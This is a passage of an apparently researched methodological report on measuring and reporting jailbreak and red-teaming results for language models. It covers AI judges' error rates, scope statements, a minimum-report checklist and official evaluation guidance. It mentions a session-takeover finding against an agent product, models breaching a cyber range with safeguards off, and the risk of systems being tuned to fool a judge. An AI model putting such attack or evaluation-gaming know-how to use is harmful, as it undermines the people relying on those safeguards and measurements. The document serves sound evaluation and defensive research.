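A representative sample of real attacks can be collected only after the attacks happen, but red-teaming can find vulnerabilities sooner. CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent users' sessions without waiting for anyone to be attacked. For that purpose, its experts only had to be at least as skilled as the attackers the product would eventually face, even if they didn't resemble typical attackers.

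Difficult tests also reveal differences between models with far fewer runs. Researchers would need about 30,000 independent tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Astra's 0.063% and Sol's 0.135% on ordinary coding tasks. They would need only about 40 independent runs per model to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 29.2% and 6.3% in AISI's scenarios. But that difference may apply only to those scenarios, as the opposite result in OpenAI's test suggests.

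Tests based on past incidents can also miss new kinds of failure. AISI says that finding failures not seen in earlier models remains an urgent and unsolved problem. An artificial test therefore gives good reason to fix any problem it finds, but weaker reason to assume that the system is safe if it finds none.

### Stating the scope of a result

The reports on Zero Energy show how to limit the claim drawn from a 100% success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that AISI disclosed: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, one of Windows' protections was off, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK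 Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, which is a reasonable response to a result that shows such break-ins are possible but not how often they will happen.

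A scope statement should name the population of requests and attackers, the settings, and the dates. For target A, it might read:

> From March 2 to March 6, 2026, we sent 500 requests for help with fraud, malware and harassment to a fixed snapshot of model A. We used English, one published jailbreak and one attempt per request, with no system prompt and the provider's filters off. We estimate that 25% of requests of this kind would get specific help under these conditions (95% interval: 16% to 34%). We did not test repeated attempts, other jailbreaks, or any product built on A.

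The researchers should then say which changes would make the estimate out of date, preferably before they know the result.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new version of A or alters its safety training | Repeat the attack with its original text, then retune it and test again |
| An operator adds a system prompt or turns filters on | Run the attack on the complete system with those settings |
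| The system gains tools, memory or internet access | Write a new success criterion that covers actions as well as text, then run a new test |
| The product opens to users with other languages or purposes | Draw new requests from that population |
| Someone publishes a stronger jailbreak, or attackers can afford more attempts | Test the new attack or the larger number of attempts |
| Only the judge changes | Rescore the saved responses and measure the new judge's error rates, without attacking A again |

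If the budget allows only one extra test, the researchers should run the same 500 requests with the filters on. If 25% succeed without filters and 4% with them, the company building the chatbot learns how well the system resists this jailbreak and how much of that resistance depends on the filters.

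## Reporting a study and reading one that leaves things out

If the researchers testing target A published only their 30% attack success rate, readers couldn't tell how many of the 150 flagged responses were harmful, which version of A produced them, or how many attempts each request received. Several researchers have proposed lists of what such a paper should contain. The lists overlap but conflict in places.

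### What researchers recommend

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that a study define what it measures, compare only quantities that mean the same thing, check that answering each request would break the criterion, and report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack. They aim this advice at studies that compare attack success rates, not at teams that only want to show a jailbreak exists.

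Gao asks for the judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample, and for a test on harmful responses with harmless text added. Precision and recall (the TPR) determine the FPR only if the paper also gives the share of harmful responses in that sample:

**FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision × harmful share / (1 − harmful share)**

For the invented judge, with a TPR of 0.85 and a precision of 88% on a half-harmful sample, the formula gives the original FPR of 0.12. If the paper left out the harmful share and a reader guessed a quarter, the formula would give 0.04, and correcting A's 30% would then give 32% instead of 25%. Readers would not have to guess if the paper published the four counts behind these figures.

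Fiedler prefers reporting Youden's J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals. Two models can have the same J and different error rates, so a paper needs the TPR and FPR as well. Fiedler also points out that sharing one calibration set saves less labour than it seems to, because researchers need labels from every model to check whether sharing is justified. Once they have checked a judge on a group of models, they can reuse the result in later studies of that group. If the models are behind an API, they can reuse it only until the provider changes one of them.

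Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats of every verdict, a confidence interval for the flip rate, and more than one judge. Using more than one judge matters most for comparisons. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should clearly beat the other. Twelve of the expected results held in every repeat by the main judge, but only eight held under every judge that scored them. Five repeats would add little precision to a single ASR. If A's judge has a flip rate of 5%, averaging five verdicts on each of the 500 responses would narrow the margin of error from 4.0 points to 3.8, at five times the scoring cost. Repeating the verdicts on a sample is enough to measure the flip rate, and the money saved would be better spent on human labels.

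In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper on AI judges of search results, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) recommend repeating the human check whenever the judge may have changed and comparing human and AI labels item by item. As a warning, they cite work on chatbots in which an automatic score could rank the systems perfectly while its agreement with people on individual items was between 0.12 and 0.61.

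One of their recommendations conflicts with the others. Dietz and colleagues advise organisers of shared evaluations to keep the judge's identity and prompt secret, so that developers can't tune systems to please it. They showed this risk by reordering the output of 60 search systems with the same judge that later scored it. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. But if a red-teaming paper keeps its judge secret, nobody can check the judge's error rates. I think openness is clearly better for a finished study, since the targets have already given their answers. The organisers of a leaderboard that tests new models every month could keep the current prompt private, let an outside auditor measure the judge's error rates, and publish the prompt when they replace it.

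### Official and community guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, written for outside evaluators. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until March 31, as described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. When the Network published its own guidance in July, it still cited that draft. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for the documents that developers publish about new models. Canada's industry ministry gives more general advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

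| Guidance | Covers | Advice most relevant to judged attacks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Automated tests, mostly of what models can do | Check the judge against human labels on a representative sample; use the same judge for every model; record the model version, provider and settings; keep the judge's logs; state whether safeguards were on | No |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Automated benchmarks for models and agents | Record the settings; consider publishing results for each item; limit claims to what the test supports | No |
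| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' reports | Explain what the test covers, how it ran and how the results influenced decisions | No |
| ISED | AI evaluations in general | State the purpose and the intended use; document the metrics, data and procedure | No |

None of these is a standard for red-teaming, which the Network explicitly leaves out. Its advice on judges still applies, with one reservation. The Network reasons that using the same criteria and judge for every model lets evaluators compare the outputs instead of differences in judging. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a single judge can make different mistakes on different targets, as it did on A and B. Evaluators could also follow the advice to check a "representative sample" by pooling responses from all their targets, which would hide those differences.

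The Network's advice on tuning also needs adapting for labels that measure a judge, because most of those labels should be kept for the final result. The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of test items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result, though it notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. If the researchers had divided their 200 human labels this way, they might have had only 25 harmless responses left for measuring the FPR. Three flags among those 25 would give an interval of 4% to 30%, which is too wide to be useful.

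In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers wanted more emphasis on repeated runs. They draw on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with five runs of each task, and focus mainly on the tested model, whereas Ayyagari focuses on the judge. Two agents can have the same average, but one that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time. The distinction also matters for A. With five attempts, an attacker would still succeed on 30% of requests if the same 150 always succeed, but on 83% if every request succeeds 30% of the time. Sending a hundred of the requests five times each would show which case is closer to the truth.

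The margin of error also depends on what the ASR is supposed to describe. In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of items it represents. If the same 150 of 500 requests always succeed, repeating the study with the same list would give 30% every time, but a new list of 500 could easily give 27% or 33%. A paper should therefore state whether its margin of error includes the variation from choosing different requests.

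The closest thing to an obligation is the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Network notes requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers choose whether to sign the code, and it doesn't cover independent red-teamers.

### Comparisons in system cards

Developers publish many of their red-teaming results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some developers already share further details with government institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The paper argues that they should also tell the public more, partly because they sometimes test models under severe time pressure before a release and outside experts could spot weaknesses in the method.

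Someone comparing a new model with an older one in a system card should check which judge scored each model, what that judge's error rates were, and whether the developer rescored the older model's responses after changing the judge or the test. For example, if a developer replaced the invented judge with one that has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.02, the expected ASR would fall by about 10 points even if the true rate stayed at 25%.

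Test versions matter for the same reason. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the 12% rate from AISI's early simulation. Comparing that rate with another model's result from the later, more realistic version would mean comparing results from two different tests.

### A minimum report

The table below lists what a reader needs to check the study of target A. Both the study and the entries are hypothetical. Most entries take one line, and the researchers can fill in many of them before the first attack. If they write down in advance the criterion, the sample size and the rule for counting attempts, they also can't choose whichever version gives the most striking result.

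| Item | Entry for target A |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does one published jailbreak get specific help from A with fraud, malware or harassment? |
| Requests | 500 in English; two people confirmed that the provider's policy forbids each one |
| Attack | One jailbreak, tuned on other requests; one attempt per request |
| Baseline | Same requests without the jailbreak: 70 of 500 flagged (14%) |
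| Target | Snapshot "model-a-2026-01-15" from the provider's own API; temperature 1; limit of 1,000 tokens; no system prompt; filters off |
| Judge | Snapshot "judge-2026-02-01"; temperature 0; full prompt and criterion in an appendix |
| Dates | Attacks from March 2 to March 6, 2026; scoring on March 7, in random order |
| Missing verdicts | 4 on the first call, none after a second |
| Raw result | 150 of 500 flagged: 30% (95% interval: 26% to 34%) |
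| Human labels | 200 further responses from A under the same attack: the first 100 harmful and first 100 harmless in random order; labellers did not see the verdicts |
| Labellers' agreement | A second person labelled 60 of the 200 and agreed on 56 |
| Judge's error rates on A | TPR 85 of 100 (77% to 91%); FPR 12 of 100 (7% to 20%); J 0.73 (0.64 to 0.82) |
| Repeated verdicts | Five scorings of the 200 labelled responses; the verdict varied on 9 |
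| Altered responses | Opening refusal added to the 85 harmful responses that the judge had flagged; 6 verdicts changed |
| Corrected result | 24.7% (16% to 34%), using the Rogan–Gladen correction |
| Not tested | Repeated attempts, other jailbreaks, other languages, products built on A |
| Data | Verdicts and labels public; full responses available to approved researchers |

The baseline row shows why the raw counts are worth publishing. Model A probably refused nearly all the plain requests, because the 14% of its responses that the judge flagged is close to the 12% or so of harmless responses that the judge flags by mistake. Without the second figure, a reader might take the 14% as a weakness that exists even without a jailbreak. The comparison assumes that the judge flags plain refusals about as often as the harmless responses in the calibration set, which the researchers could check by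 reading some of the 70 flagged responses.

A study that compares A with B needs a second entry for B in the rows on the target, the human labels and the error rates. It should also report the differences in TPR and FPR between A and B, with intervals. If each target faced several attacks, the same applies to every combination of target and attack that supports a main claim.

### Reading a study with gaps

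Few papers report all of this. Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors often define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. Chouldechova's team had to run new experiments for its own paper because existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A reader who cannot run new experiments can still work out which conclusions are supported by the details a paper does report.

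What a study should report depends on its claim. A claim that an attack can work needs one convincing response, which the reader may be able to check directly. A claim about a rate also needs the judge's error rates and the counting rule, and a claim that one target is safer than another needs those for both targets. A claim that a model has changed also needs versions and dates.

| Missing item | What a reader can still conclude | What stays open |
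|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rates | Verified examples are real; a very high ASR probably means that the attack often worked | Whether a low ASR means that the target is safe; which of two targets with similar ASRs is safer |
| Target's snapshot | The service gave these responses at the time of the test; targets tested on the same days can still be compared for those days | Whether today's model behaves the same way; whether a failed replication contradicts the study |
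| Judge's snapshot | The judge flagged this share in this run | Whether error rates measured at another time apply; whether a later ASR is comparable |
| Dates | If the paper names a snapshot, roughly what it would have shown with dates; if it names only an alias, some version before publication gave these responses | Which version that was, and whether the provider changed something during the test |
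| Separate calibration for each target | The corrected rate for the target that supplied the labels | The corrected rates for the others, and small differences between targets |
| Rule for counting attempts | Verified examples are real | What the percentage means, and how it compares with any other |

When a paper omits the judge's error rates, a reader can assume a plausible range based on other judges. The five judges compared at the beginning had TPRs between about 0.75 and 0.98 and FPRs between 0.02 and 0.30. If the paper's judge falls within those ranges, a reported ASR of 30% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to 38%. A reported ASR of 80% would mean a true rate of at least 74%, so the reader could still conclude that the attack usually works.

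This range is too narrow if the researchers used a very poor judge. One of the small prompted models in Gao's test would have given an ASR of 3% on a set where 45% of the responses were harmful. A low ASR from an unchecked judge is therefore almost no evidence of safety, but a high one still deserves attention.

If the paper publishes its responses, reading a few helps more than borrowing a range. Suppose a reader picks 20 of A's flagged responses at random and finds all 20 harmful. The judge's precision is then probably at least 84%, so at least about 25% of the 500 responses were both flagged and harmful. If 20 random unflagged responses are all harmless, probably no more than 16% of the unflagged responses are harmful, which adds at most 11 points to the 30% that were flagged. Reading these 40 responses takes about half an hour and narrows the likely range for the true rate among the 500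 to roughly 25% to 41%. Examples that the authors selected for the paper can't be used for this, because authors naturally choose clear ones.

For comparisons that rely on one calibration set, ask how different the judge's error rates would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a paper uses A's error rates for both targets and finds that B's corrected rate is 20 points higher. If both true rates were really 25%, and the TPRs were equal, the judge's FPR on B would have to be about 19 points higher than on A:

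**Required difference in FPR = corrected gap × J / (1 − true rate) = 0.20 × 0.73 / 0.75 = 0.19**

A corrected gap of 5 points would need a difference of only about 5 points, which is plausible. A difference of 19 points is less likely but possible, since Llama Guard's FPR differed by 42 points between two targets in *MultiBreak*. Readers can look for reasons to expect such a difference, such as one target declining plainly while the other tells a harmless story. Fiedler also warns that near-ties remain fragile even when the judge's J looks similar on both models.

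Missing version details matter most for claims about the present. If a paper names only an alias but gives test dates, the provider's release notes may show which version the alias pointed to. Without those dates, a reader can still infer that the tests took place between the model's release and the paper's first appearance. A reader who repeats the attack and gets a lower success rate cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the provider has since fixed the weakness.

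If a paper reports only how often its AI judge agrees with human labels, the reader can compare that rate with the share of responses in the sample that humans labeled harmless. A judge that never flags anything would agree with the human labels at that same rate.

### Costs and hazards

The most common objection to this is that human labels are expensive. RAND also describes expert grading as expensive and slow, and A's researchers had to read roughly 400 responses to find 100 harmful ones, which is about five hours' work for one person at an ordinary pace. A team that can't label that many can label a random sample of 20 flagged and 20 unflagged responses and publish the error rates with their wide ranges, which is much better than publishing no error rates. If even that is impossible, the team can report the share of responses that the judge flagged and make no claim about the share that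 was harmful.

The Network leaves open which of its practices evaluators with little money should put first. For red-teaming, they could sensibly start by saving the responses, settings, dates and version strings, which costs almost nothing. Nobody can recover these records later, and the study can't be repaired without them. Evaluators could then add a small random sample of human labels, followed by a second judge and then repeated verdicts. Checks on altered responses cost little once the labels exist, because the researchers already know which responses are harmful.

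Reading hundreds of threats or descriptions of abuse can also harm the people who do the labelling. Smaller samples, short sessions and the freedom to skip a response or a whole subject help. Skipping can bias the judge's measured error rate, because the responses people skip may be the ones the judge gets wrong. The paper should state how many responses were skipped and, if they all come from one subject, report no error rate for that subject.

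Asking labellers only to correct the judge's verdicts saves them some reading but may lead them to accept wrong ones. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to go along with it even when it was plainly wrong. If a team has to show the verdicts, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting some deliberately wrong labels and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers who miss most of the planted errors are not providing an independent check.

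Publishing full responses can do harm because they may contain working instructions for fraud or malware. Researchers can instead publish a table with one row per response, giving the request's subject, the attempt number, the verdict, the human label if there is one, and the date. Anyone can then recalculate the ASR under another counting rule, the judge's error rates and the intervals. Only checking the labels themselves or scoring with a new judge requires the full responses, which the researchers can share privately with people they trust. If they also publish a checksum of the file of responses, anyone who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has edited it.

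Publishing a working jailbreak is a separate decision from reporting the study. Telling the provider first gives it time to respond, but the provider may then change the model, so researchers should finish collecting the model's outputs before they disclose the jailbreak. If they withhold the exact text, they can still describe the type of attack, how they tuned it and how many attempts they allowed. Others could then test the general method, but they could not confirm the original success rate.

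*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that providers may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Researchers can ask for approved research access to prevent this, but their paper should then state which model version they tested. They can avoid the problem for the judge by running an open model on their own computers.

Sending the requests in random order keeps the results useful if the provider suspends the account partway through. If the provider closed the account after 350 of A's 500 requests, those 350 would still be a random sample of the whole list, and the margin of error on a 30% ASR would grow only from 4 points to about 5. If the researchers had sent the requests by category, starting with fraud, then malware, then harassment, they might have no results for harassment.

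Retiring a model hinders replication more than reporting. The paper can still include every item in the minimum report if the researchers kept their records. It should also state that nobody can attack the original target again. Researchers can send the same requests to the replacement, but that tests a different model. A retired judge is easier to replace, and practitioners' guides that Fiedler cites already recommend running the new judge on the same labelled set.
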